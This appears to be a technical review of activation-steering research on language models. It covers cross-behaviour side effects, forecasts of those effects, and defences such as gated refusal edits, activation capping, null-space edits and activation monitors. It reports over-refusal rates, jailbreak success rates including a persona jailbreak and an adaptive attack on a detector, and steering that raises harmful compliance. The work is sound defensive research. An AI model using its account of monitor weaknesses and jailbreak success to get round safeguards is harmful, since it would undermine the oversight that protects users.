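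### Steering 67 behaviours one at a time

*SteeringSafety* steers a handful of behaviours and measures the effect on others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) takes both the behaviours it steers and those it measures from a single list of 67, which includes refusal strictness, empathy, humour and a preference for small code changes. It presents the results in a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured behaviour.

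They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts and kept it as a row of the matrix only if adding it reliably changed that behaviour. This left 52 rows for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. Behaviours they could not steer stayed in the matrix as columns.

Ong and colleagues tested each direction on 96 prompts, 16 from each of six contexts such as coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. They first found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed fluent, then generated four answers to every prompt at each of five strengths within that range. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer for all 67 behaviours, usually on a scale from 1 to 4.

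Each entry in the matrix is a slope averaged over prompts. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ratings as a function of strength. Suppose strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 give average empathy ratings of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is then 0.1 rating points per unit of strength, or 0.4 points over the whole range.

To separate real effects from noise, they compared each average slope with its variation across prompts and applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%. By this standard, steering one behaviour changed another in 33% of the tested pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 49% on Gemma-3-12B and 50% on Qwen. A typical direction had 22 to 33 side effects.

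Most effects were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. The experiment could reliably detect effects as small as about half that. On the two larger models, more than a fifth of the significant effects exceeded half a point. Steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies clearly raised its tendency to offer unrequested suggestions by 1.09 points, the largest effect on that model.

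### One dominant pattern

These hundreds of side effects are strongly correlated. A single pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Directions at one end make the model give more examples, explanation and unrequested suggestions, while those at the other end make its answers punchier and more minimal.

The pattern remained after Ong and colleagues removed the relationship between ratings and answer length that they found in unsteered answers, so it is not just a tendency of the judge to rate long answers differently. It is also not built into the list of behaviours, since the largest pattern in the ratings of unsteered answers explains only 9% to 10% of the variance in those ratings.

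This makes an edit easier to audit, because a developer can first check whether it makes answers longer or shorter. But on the Gemma models, the pattern accounts for 41% to 43% of the squared effects on four core safety behaviours, compared with about 70% of the squared effects overall. On Qwen, the figure for safety is 60%. A developer who checked only for elaboration could miss more than half of the change in Gemma's safety behaviours.

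Ong and colleagues estimate that each matrix contains the equivalent of about five independent patterns, whereas shuffled versions contain 23 to 26. This low number also casts some doubt on superposition as the main explanation for these side effects, because chance overlap among many features would presumably scatter effects in many unrelated directions.

### Random directions as a control

Ong and colleagues tested whether pushing a model in any direction produces the same side effects, using random directions at 7.5 times the normal strength. Ratings moved by about 0.007 points, a tiny fraction of the median side effect. This suggests that the side effects depend on the behaviour chosen, but the control covered only six entries of the matrix with one random seed.

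Other experiments with random directions disagree about how harmless they are:

- *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on five of six models and made the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, behave erratically.
- *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model's stories towards or away from social events. At the two highest strengths, a random direction lowered the social measure by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points.
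- *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) adjusts the strength of the push to the context. With random directions, average accuracy over 11 tasks usually fell by 8 to 16 points.

Differences in strength could reconcile these findings. A rotation leaves an activation's length unchanged, so it can't overwhelm the original signal, and Ong and colleagues limited their normal strengths to those that preserved fluent text. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the random direction did measurable harm only at high strengths, which fits the account that too large a push disrupts a model whatever its direction. The losses in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* may have another cause, because its method tunes the strength for a target task, and tuning can make even a random direction affect the output.

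The control matters most for Ong and colleagues' results on Qwen. They set strength relative to the length of a typical activation, with limits of 0.008 to 0.06 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.3 to 0.8 on Qwen. If a push is 0.8 times as long as the activation and perpendicular to it, rescaling shrinks everything else to about 78% of its usual size. Some of Qwen's side effects could therefore come from the size of the push, and a control with six entries is too small to rule this out.

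Random directions also help measure the intended effect. At the lower of the two strengths in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steering away from social events reduced the measure by about 24 points relative to no steering, but by only 17.8 points relative to steering along a random direction. Without the random control, all 24 points would have appeared to come from the chosen direction. However, the comparison used only one random direction, and another might have moved the measure by a different amount.

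### Why similarity is a poor guide

Ong and colleagues found that when steering towards either of two behaviours changes the other, the two side effects often have opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity cannot predict this difference on its own, because it is the same whichever of the two directions is steered. This limits a check that developers might use before steering, which is to compare the new direction with the refusal direction and proceed if the cosine is small. The check assumes that directions affect each other only to the extent that they are similar.

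Among pairs where both effects were significant, between 18% and 26% had opposite signs (39 pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 95 on Gemma-3-12B and 53 on Qwen). Nearly all of these pairs kept their signs when Ong and colleagues repeated the analysis on each half of the prompts.

No symmetric measure of similarity, meaning any $f$ for which $f(a, b) = f(b, a)$, can predict such a pair correctly. The cosine between thoroughness and uncertainty, for example, is the same in either order, so it gives the same forecast for both effects. If one effect is positive and the other negative, that forecast must be wrong about at least one.

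This argument limits how accurate similarity measures can be, but the limit is fairly high. A perfect symmetric measure would predict 87% to 91% of the signs in this group correctly, because it would get one of the two signs right in each opposite pair and both right in every other pair. Asymmetry alone doesn't explain why the cosine performs so much worse in practice. On behaviours held out from the fit, the cosine explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best alternative similarity measure explained 23%.

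The check against the refusal direction did particularly badly. If it worked, directions with a higher cosine to refusal would increase refusals more, but the correlations were slightly negative on all three models. The margins of error do not rule out a weak positive relationship, but a low cosine with the refusal direction is not good evidence that an edit is safe.

This is consistent with the calculation in *Steering Externalities*, which concerns a harmfulness score at the layer of the edit. Ong and colleagues measured the model's output, after later layers had processed the change.

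### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' own forecast tries to account for those later layers. It represents the behaviour being steered and the behaviour being measured in different ways, so it can give a different answer for each order. It needs three ingredients:

- The steering direction $v_i$ for the behaviour that the developer wants to change.
- A linear map $W$, which predicts an activation four or five layers later from the activation at the layer of the edit.
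- A probe $r_j$ for the other behaviour, which estimates the judge's rating from the activation at the later layer.

The map and the probes come from between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model. The full matrix needed about 128,000 steered ones. The predicted side effect is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = r_j \cdot W v_i$$

A small example shows how two behaviours can affect each other with opposite signs. Let behaviour A have the direction $(1, 0)$ and behaviour B the direction $(0, 1)$, and let each behaviour's probe equal its direction. Suppose the intervening layers turn $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$ into $(-0.5, 1)$. Steering A then changes B's probe reading by +0.5, while steering B changes A's by −0.5. The original directions are perpendicular, so a check based on their cosine would have predicted no effect.

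To test the forecast, Ong and colleagues hid one behaviour's measured effects at a time, predicted them, and checked the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects. The predicted sign was correct in 68% of these cases on Gemma-3-4B, 78% on Gemma-3-12B and 71% on Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

The propagation forecast's advantage over cosine similarity is much less certain. The cosine got 66%, 75% and 67% of the signs right on the tenth of cases where it predicted the largest effects. In a matched comparison, the propagation forecast was ahead on all three models, but the lead was not distinguishable from zero on any single model. Its clearer advantage is that developers can also use it for behaviours that nobody knows how to steer, because it needs only a probe for the second behaviour, whereas the cosine needs a working steering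 direction for both.

The forecast was better than the cosine at ranking a new direction's side effects from most negative to most positive. Its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, against 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Repeating the measurements would give a correlation of 0.83 to 0.91, so the forecast leaves most of the reproducible pattern unexplained. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. On all 67, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.30.

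The forecast is weakest on the four core safety behaviours, where a safety team would need it most. The correlation was only 0.18 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.23 on Qwen, and these estimates are noisy because they rest on only four behaviours per direction.

The forecast is also better at predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease than by how much. Some behaviours change easily whatever a developer steers, so their average sensitivity predicts the largest effects better than the forecast does. When Ong and colleagues picked five likely side effects for each steering direction, they found a truly large one 42% to 54% of the time using average sensitivity and 25% to 34% of the time using the forecast. A developer would have to run steering experiments to learn those averages, but could then reuse them for new directions.

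Most of the forecast's errors seem to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues replaced the map's predicted activation change with the change they measured after steering the model, accuracy improved noticeably on Gemma-3-12B but hardly at all on the other models. The probes were trained on unsteered text, and steering may produce activations unlike any in their training data.

### Forecasts for SAE features

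SAE features have statistics that a plain direction lacks, such as how often they are active and which other features are active alongside them. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether these statistics predict which features can be steered with few side effects. It used 300 features from each of GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

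Duan added each feature's decoder direction at strength 1 to the last token of many passages and recorded the change in the scores for possible next tokens. Write $\Delta_i$ for the change in passage $i$ and $\bar{\Delta}$ for the average change over $n$ passages. Effect stability is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \left|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar{\Delta})\right|$$

A value of 1 means the feature pushes the output along the same line in every passage. Hoang and colleagues compared contexts with one another instead of with the average, so their agreement scores are not on the same scale.

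The other measure, collateral spread, counts how many features in a later layer change by more than 0.05. Duan divides this count by the average size of the change in next-token scores, so that a feature doesn't score well just because it has little effect. A feature that changes 30 later features and shifts next-token scores by an average of 10 has an adjusted spread of 3. One that changes only 12 later features but shifts the scores by an average of 2 has an adjusted spread of 6, which is worse.

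Duan based the forecasts on statistics that can be computed without steering: how closely other features' directions crowd a feature's own, how its activity is distributed, which features are active with it, and how strongly its direction points at particular output tokens. In the table, the forecast columns give rank correlations between predicted and measured values on held-out features, using signed stability and the unadjusted count of disturbed features. The remaining columns use new passages to compare features that Duan's method had predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy.

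| Model | Stability forecast | Spread forecast | Stability, clean / messy | Adjusted spread, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.21 / 0.28 |

The correlations are respectable, but using the predictions to choose features had mixed results. On GPT-2-small, the features predicted to be clean were significantly better on both stability and spread, though the evidence on spread was weaker. On Pythia they were better only on stability. On Gemma and Llama they were better only on spread, and the difference on Gemma was just 4%. The Llama result is the most useful for current practice, with 26% less adjusted spread and no difference in the overall size of the effect.

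No single statistic best predicted how far the disturbance would spread in every model. In GPT-2-small, steering features with many close neighbours disturbed more features later in the model, as one would expect if overlapping directions cause the damage. In Llama and Pythia, the best predictor was how strongly the feature's direction affects the output tokens. A developer would therefore need to refit the forecast for each model, which means steering some of its features first.

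The results also depend on the choice of SAE. When Duan replaced Llama's SAEs with versions four times as large, the forecasts still beat simple baselines, but selecting features improved only stability. With the original SAEs, it had improved only spread.

These experiments used very weak edits, and Duan measured internal changes and next-token scores on Wikipedia text. O'Brien and colleagues' worst losses came from holding a feature at 12 for every token. In Duan's one test of different strengths, on GPT-2-small, the advantage in spread had already faded at a strength of 2. It is an open question whether editing a feature with little predicted spread would also preserve mathematical ability or avoid over-refusal.

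### What judges and benchmarks miss

A benchmark with fixed answers can show that a steered model gets more questions wrong, but it can miss changes in what the model normally writes. In Siu and colleagues' test of political opinions, Llama-3.1-8B gave neither of the permitted answers in 67% of trials. They switched to comparing the probabilities of the two options, which always yields an opinion. The political shifts they report are therefore shifts in a forced choice, and a user who asked Llama the same questions might often have seen it choose neither option.

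For questions without fixed options, Siu and colleagues stopped the models after 64 tokens, so damage that builds up over a long answer would not appear in the scores.

A judge model can rate long answers for qualities that have no answer key, such as empathy or flattery. Its ratings revealed side effects on tone and initiative that a multiple-choice test couldn't have detected. But a steered model could get a high rating for explanation by writing a detailed, well-organised solution that is wrong. Most of Ong and colleagues' 67 behaviours describe how a model responds, and high scores on them don't guarantee correct answers.

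Judges can also agree and still be wrong. A second judge ranked the answers in Ong and colleagues' study almost exactly as the first did, with a correlation of 0.93. But when a human rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the human's and judge's rankings reached the planned level of agreement on only four. Harmful-intent detection and empathy were among those four, with correlations of 0.99 or higher, while the lowest correlation across the 15 was 0.30. The human check was small, with 20 answers per behaviour and a single rater. The rater was one of the researchers and started from drafts by a language model.

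Siu and colleagues' judges agreed with people more on clear-cut questions than on social behaviour. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, they scored 0.92 for harmful answers and 0.86 for made-up facts. Earlier work had found 0.71 for the social tests. The behaviours that changed most in *SteeringSafety* include some of the hardest to score reliably.

Neither study tested an edited model against a determined attacker. Ong and colleagues used borderline requests, and Siu and colleagues used undisguised harmful ones. Goyal and Daumé's jailbreak tests suggest that an edit could have only a small effect on either study's safety measures and still greatly weaken the model's protection against attackers.

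## Ways to limit the damage

Since forecasts miss many side effects, researchers have also tried to design less harmful interventions. They apply edits only on suspicious prompts, limit how far an edit can move an activation, or shape the edit so that it leaves benign activations unchanged. A developer can also read the activations without changing them. These methods often remove most of the average damage, but some of the remaining damage affects harmless requests that the defence mistakes for harmful ones.

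### Editing only some prompts

In conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, a similarity threshold switches the edit on. In simplified form, with $c$ for a reference vector that represents harmful prompts and $\tau$ for the threshold, the rule is

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha r & \text{if } \cos(h, c) > \tau \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If this gate wrongly triggers the edit on 2% of benign prompts, and the edit lowers the score on each by 10 points, the average loss across benign prompts is only 0.2 points, too small for most benchmarks to detect. But the gate responds to similarity with harmful prompts, so its mistakes won't be spread evenly. If 4% of benign prompts are borderline and all the mistakes fall among them, half the borderline prompts trigger the edit, and the average score on borderline prompts drops by 5 points.

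A gate can also wrongly trigger on an entire harmless subject. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) reran CAST on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All three scored 0% on both GSM8K and a harder mathematics test, but still answered nearly as many of XSTest's safe prompts as before. Sheng and colleagues think the gate misclassified mathematics problems as malicious prompts.

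CAST did much better in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, where Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) used it to reduce toxic language. They chose settings that kept the drop in MMLU score within 3%, and Qwen2.5-7B's score stayed at 74%. The 0% scores may therefore come from a badly chosen threshold rather than a flaw shared by all similarity gates.

A gate can also stay closed when it should open. On its own, Qwen2.5-7B blocked 25% of attacks that used AIM, a jailbreak that gives the model an unscrupulous persona. CAST did not change that rate, while adding a refusal vector to every prompt blocked all of the attacks.

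Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues replace the on-off switch with a gate $g$ between 0 and 1, computed separately for each token:

$$h' = (1 - g)\,h + g\,T(h)$$

Here $T$ can be any steering edit. At $g = 0.1$, the activation receives a tenth of the edit. The gate is a small classifier at each layer, trained on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences.

The soft gate improved all three steering methods on all three models tested. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding a difference in means to every token reduced toxic output from 29.4% to 14.2%, and using the gate reduced it to 9.8%. Both reductions come from the best settings within the same limits on lost accuracy and fluency. Because a gated edit does less harm to neutral text, the operator can steer more strongly before reaching those limits.

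In one demonstration, researchers steered a model away from bananas. Without the gate, the model continued a fairy tale about an old man and his two sons with a remark about computer programming. With the gate, it continued the story. But when the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, the gated model avoided the fruit by rambling about text files. The gate protected the unrelated prompt but did not reduce the damage when the edit was applied.

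### Choosing between two edits

Cao, Yang and Zhao, in *SCANS*, use a gate to choose the direction of the edit. Their method adds the refusal vector if the prompt looks harmful and subtracts it otherwise, so it tries to reduce over-refusal and protect against harmful requests at the same time. (An earlier comparison with ablation called this method SCAN.)

To classify a prompt, SCANS appends an agreeable opening such as "Sure" and measures how the final activation changes. On harmful prompts, the change tends to point in a characteristic direction. SCANS averages it over known harmful prompts and compares each new prompt's change with that average. The edit is

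$$h' = h + \sigma \alpha r$$

where $\sigma$ is 1 if the similarity reaches a threshold and −1 if it doesn't.

On Llama-2-7B, SCANS cut the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 58% to 9.2% and on OKTest from 53.7% to 0.3%. It also lowered the refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe prompts from 100% to 93.5%. These rates depend heavily on the threshold (see table).

| Threshold | XSTest, safe | OKTest | XSTest, unsafe |
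|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 71.0 |
| 0.75 | 9.2 | 0.3 | 93.5 |
| 0.70 | 33.2 | 8.3 | 99.5 |
| 0.65 | 46.0 | 33.7 | 99.5 |
| 0.60 | 65.2 | 50.0 | 100.0 |

Raising or lowering the threshold by 0.05 from 0.75 adds more than 20 points of error on either the safe or the unsafe XSTest prompts. At 0.60, the edited model refuses more safe XSTest prompts than the original did. Cao and colleagues chose 0.75 based on these same results, so their main figures come from a gate tuned on the test prompts. A new mix of requests would probably need a different threshold.

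SCANS also has no setting that leaves a prompt unedited, so it edits even the many harmless prompts that the model would have answered anyway. That may be why Llama-2-7B lost 6.7 points on MMLU, more than the "within 5%" that the paper's text gives for models of this size. Llama-2-13B lost only 0.6 points, and the two sizes of another model, Vicuna, differed in the same direction. Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models tolerate the edit better.

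*NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate gate to decide whether to intervene. It generates three safe variants of each prompt on the same topic, framed for example as a risk analysis or a request for a lawful alternative, and compares the activation at the prompt's last token with those of the variants. If the prompt's activation is close to those of the variants, the method leaves the model alone. Otherwise, it pushes the activation either towards refusal or towards a helpful, harmless reading of the request.

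The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on 2,416 jailbreak prompts and 2,925 harmless ones from XSTest and OR-Bench's hard subset. The last two rows come from versions with parts removed.

| Defence | Jailbreaks not blocked (%) | Harmless prompts blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 30.3 |
| Safety direction, no gate | 23.9 | 33.5 |
| NeuroArmor | 1.6 | 22.1 |
| NeuroArmor, gate using one measurement | 6.0 | 50.8 |
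| NeuroArmor, no gate | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Without its gate, NeuroArmor blocked everything, so its precision comes from selecting when to act and which edit to use. The first column slightly exaggerates the gain, since it counts any unblocked answer, even gibberish, as a success for the attacker. A GPT-4 judge found harmful answers in 25.7% of cases without a defence and 0.9% with NeuroArmor.

NeuroArmor blocked fewer harmless prompts overall, but it still blocked 47.8% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, down from 65.4%. One possible cause is that it usually builds the variants from fixed templates, choosing the template by checking the prompt against a list of words such as "hack" and "bomb". A harmless prompt that contains one of these words gets the variants meant for risky requests.

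Lin and colleagues found identical scores with and without NeuroArmor on MMLU, GSM8K and a programming test, and the detector never fired on any of the questions. This is good evidence that the gate stays closed on ordinary exam questions, but it can't show how the edit affects a model's abilities when the gate opens by mistake. They make a similar point and treat the borderline prompts as the more informative test.

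The operator can also trade some protection for fewer false alarms by editing an earlier layer. At the second-to-last layer, 10.3% of jailbreaks got through and the model blocked only 6.0% of harmless prompts. The 6.0% is surprisingly far below the unedited model's 30.3%, and Lin and colleagues do not explain the size of the drop. An attacker who optimised a suffix against the detector's measurements succeeded 15.6% of the time, so the 1.6% figure holds only for attackers who don't adapt.

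### Activation capping

Activation capping limits an edit according to how far an activation has strayed, whereas a gate controls which prompts receive an edit. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the persona that chat models adopt by default, introduced the method. The axis is a difference in means that points from the model's average activation when it plays other characters, such as a hermit or a ghost, to its average when it answers as itself (the Assistant end). Many jailbreaks work by assigning the model a new character, which moves its activations away from the Assistant end.

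Write $v$ for the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ for the lowest projection that the operator will accept. The edit is

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Despite its name, the cap in this application sets a minimum for how far an activation extends along the axis. With $\tau = 6$, an activation that extends 8 units stays as it is, while one that extends only 2 units gets 4 more to reach 6. Plain addition of 4 units would have moved both.

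The floor is the 25th percentile of projections in a large collection of ordinary and role-played answers. *The Assistant Axis* notes that the average answer in the default persona projects to about the same value. A fair share of normal activations must therefore fall slightly below the floor and receive a small push, although capping is still gentler than a constant push.

Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They reduced harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models in the study, so a 60% reduction still leaves many successful attacks. The search for the best settings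 used the same kinds of jailbreaks and tests, which makes the result somewhat optimistic.

Capping seems most likely to damage the model's ability to play a character on request, which none of the four tests measures. The study found that activations drift away from the Assistant end when users ask for a particular authorial voice, disclose emotional distress or discuss whether the model is conscious. Many of these conversations are harmless. In one test, a capped Qwen still accepted the role of an information broker involved in insider trading but steered the user towards ethical alternatives. That was the right response to a jailbreak, but it might frustrate a novelist who needs a convincing villain.

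Firmer evidence points to a problem outside English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Two independent runs in Swahili agreed at 0.89, so noise explains little of the gap.

Yoo and colleagues measured where the model's default answers lie relative to the floor that the original study had calibrated in English. Only the English default was above it. In the other 30 languages, capping would raise the average default activation, most of all in languages with the least text on the web. They did not generate any capped answers, so nobody yet knows how much worse a capped model would be in Swahili, for example. A developer who tested capping only in English would miss whatever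 damage it does in other languages. They suggest the obvious remedy of calibrating the floor separately for each language.

### The null-space constraint

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, uses neither a threshold nor a floor. It computes a different edit for each activation by multiplying the activation by a matrix:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The aim is a matrix $\Delta$ for which $\Delta h$ is zero on benign prompts and equals the refusal vector $r$ on malicious ones.

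To get the zero, collect the activations of many benign prompts as the columns of a matrix $H_b$ and require

$$\Delta H_b = 0$$

This holds if every row of $\Delta$ is perpendicular to every benign activation in the sample. The set of all vectors with this property is the null space of $H_b$. To find it, Sheng and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^{\top}$. Each eigenvalue is the total squared extent of the benign activations along its eigenvector, so an eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that no benign activation uses. With those eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat{U}$, the matrix

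$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$$

deletes everything that the benign sample uses and keeps the rest. If $\Delta = \tilde{\Delta}P$, then $\Delta H_b = 0$ whatever $\tilde{\Delta}$ is. That leaves $\tilde{\Delta}$ free for the second aim, and regularised least squares fits it so that $\Delta h$ comes close to $r$ on malicious prompts.

In a small example of what this means for benign inputs outside the sample, activations have three entries and the benign sample is $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 3, 0)$. The null space is the third axis. If malicious prompts produce $(2, 1, 4)$, the fitted edit adds $r$ multiplied by a quarter of the third entry. It therefore adds the whole refusal vector $r$ to the malicious activations and nothing to the two benign ones.

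A new benign prompt at $(5, -1, 0)$ also gets none of the refusal vector, because it lies in the same plane as the sample. The constraint therefore protects every linear combination of the sampled activations. But a benign prompt at $(1, 2, 0.4)$ gets a tenth of the refusal vector, and a borderline one at $(2, 1, 2)$ gets half. Outside the sample's span, a prompt is better protected the less it resembles the malicious ones along the remaining directions.

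In a real model, the exact constraint usually can't be met. Benign activations vary at least slightly in every direction, so a large enough sample leaves no null space. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat a chosen percentage of the eigenvalues, starting with the smallest, as zero. The edit on the benign sample is then small instead of zero, and it grows with the strength $\lambda$. The sample also contains only activations from the last token of each prompt, so the derivation doesn't directly cover the tokens of an answer.

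The table shows how the method performed against seven jailbreaks and the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks blocked | XSTest answered | GSM8K | Gemma-2-9B: attacks blocked | XSTest answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 97.2 | 96 | 24.7 | 82.0 | 79 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100.0 | 71.6 | 1 | 99.4 | 6.0 | 0 |
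| CAST | 67.3 | 93.6 | 0 | 73.0 | 76.4 | 0 |
| Circuit breaking | 86.6 | 72.8 | 17 | 70.1 | 81.6 | 73 |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 95 | 98.2 | 79.2 | 79 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all the protection of a constant refusal vector with almost none of the damage. Compliance on XSTest fell on all three models in the study, by three, four and seven prompts out of 250. This is roughly what one would expect from the example for borderline requests. Sheng and colleagues did not use OR-Bench, where such losses would be easier to see.

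The comparison between AlphaSteer and other methods is less convincing. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking lowered Qwen's GSM8K score from 96% to 17%, whereas Zou and colleagues found that it barely lowered the scores of two other models. Sheng and colleagues may have tuned AlphaSteer more carefully than the other methods. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods, their own did best, and AlphaSteer did worse than plain addition on Qwen2.5-7B, where 16.3% of output was still toxic with AlphaSteer and 14.2% with plain addition.

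AlphaSteer may overfit when data are scarce, because its matrix has so many parameters. The geometry supports this. A sample of 32 activations spans at most 32 dimensions, so in a 4,096-dimensional space the exact constraint leaves at least 4,064 dimensions free. A new benign prompt's activation will have components in many of them.

The choice of benign prompts therefore matters as much as the mathematics. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for collateral damage, uses a version of AlphaSteer whose benign prompts come from Alpaca's ordinary instructions and CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should decline. Including borderline-safe prompts should extend the protected region to where over-refusal occurs, much as borderline examples in the retain set did for X-Boundary. These prompts also shrink the null space, so if a jailbreak's activation resembles theirs, less of that activation remains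 to trigger the edit.

### Replacing the layer that receives the edit

The repairs described so far adjust the edit, but Supervised Transcoder Replacement (*STR*; Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead. It replaces the feed-forward part of one layer with a transcoder, a much wider network that computes roughly the same output from a few active features. If target and non-target behaviours share fewer features in the transcoder, a steering vector should be able to change the target behaviour without disturbing the others.

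They train the transcoder under steering instead of hoping for a good separation. An auxiliary vector pushes on its features during training, and the loss has three parts:

- With the push on, the model should show the target behaviour more strongly.
- With the push on, its answers to harmful requests should match those of the original, unsteered model.
- With the push off, all its output should match the original's.

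Afterwards they freeze the transcoder, discard the auxiliary vector and fit ordinary steering vectors to the new features.

The experiments targeted corrigibility, a model's stated willingness to accept correction. The side effect was compliance with harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on three sets of requests not used in training. The two steering methods are a difference in means (CAA) and a trained vector (SSV). Neither is designed to preserve refusals.

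| Model | No steering | CAA | CAA with STR | SSV | SSV with STR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.4 | 45.9 | 14.5 | 42.5 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2 | 25.8 | 14.4 | 20.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.9 | 32.8 | 12.3 | 35.0 | 12.9 |

On the Gemma models, STR removed about 90% of the increase that steering had caused. Steering did less harm on Llama, so there was less to repair. STR mostly preserved the target behaviour. With SSV, the corrigibility score rose by about 11 points on Llama and 2 on Gemma-3-12B and stayed level on Gemma-3-4B. With CAA, it dropped by just under a point on the two smaller models.

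However, installing the transcoder changes the model even without steering. In Yu and colleagues' test, installation alone raised Gemma-3-12B's corrigibility score from 73.2% to 78.2%, so part of the apparent steering effect on that model comes from the transcoder itself.

STR also protects only the behaviour that the developer names in advance. The main experiments measure corrigibility and harmful compliance, but not accuracy or over-refusal. On Llama, steering with STR lowered the attack success rate below that of the unsteered model, which could mean that the model had become more cautious in general. Testing a list of behaviours like the 67 in Ong and colleagues' study would show whether the side effects had disappeared or moved to other behaviours.

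### Reading instead of editing

A monitor reads the activations and raises a flag, stops the answer or passes the conversation to a stricter check. It can do damage only through false alarms, like the probes that Zou and colleagues compared with rerouting.

Activations seem to carry enough information to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. On XSTest, the SCANS classifier by itself had a better combined score for precision and recall than Llama Guard and two commercial moderation services, and only GPT-4 scored higher. Zou and colleagues' probes also came fairly close to matching rerouting's performance.

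When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate monitor can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it flags 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Blocking all the flagged requests would annoy many people for little benefit, but sending them to a slower, more accurate check would be reasonable. An edit is harder to use this way because it changes the answer before anyone can check whether the edit was needed.

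How a signal is used should also depend on how well it predicts harm. *The Assistant Axis* proposes projecting a deployed model's activations onto the paper's axis to measure live whether the model is drifting from its Assistant persona. In experiments with Qwen3-32B, the projection in one turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the next. That correlation is useful for flagging conversations but far too weak for blocking them. A model playing an angel is about as far from the Assistant as one playing a demon, though the demon gives more harmful answers. A monitor calibrated in English would also flag an ordinary conversation in Swahili as drift.

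Unlike editing, monitoring can't make an overcautious model more helpful. NeuroArmor and SCANS both reduced the original model's refusals, whereas a monitor can only add to them. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, Llama Guard blocked 9.6% of the harmless prompts, while the unedited model refused 30.3%. The lower figure presumably counts only the prompts that Llama Guard itself blocked, because a model behind a filter would still make its own refusals.

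The evidence for all these repairs comes from research on open models, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Even the larger models used to test capping were not frontier models and did not use step-by-step reasoning. *The Assistant Axis* describes turning capping into a production system as an open challenge.
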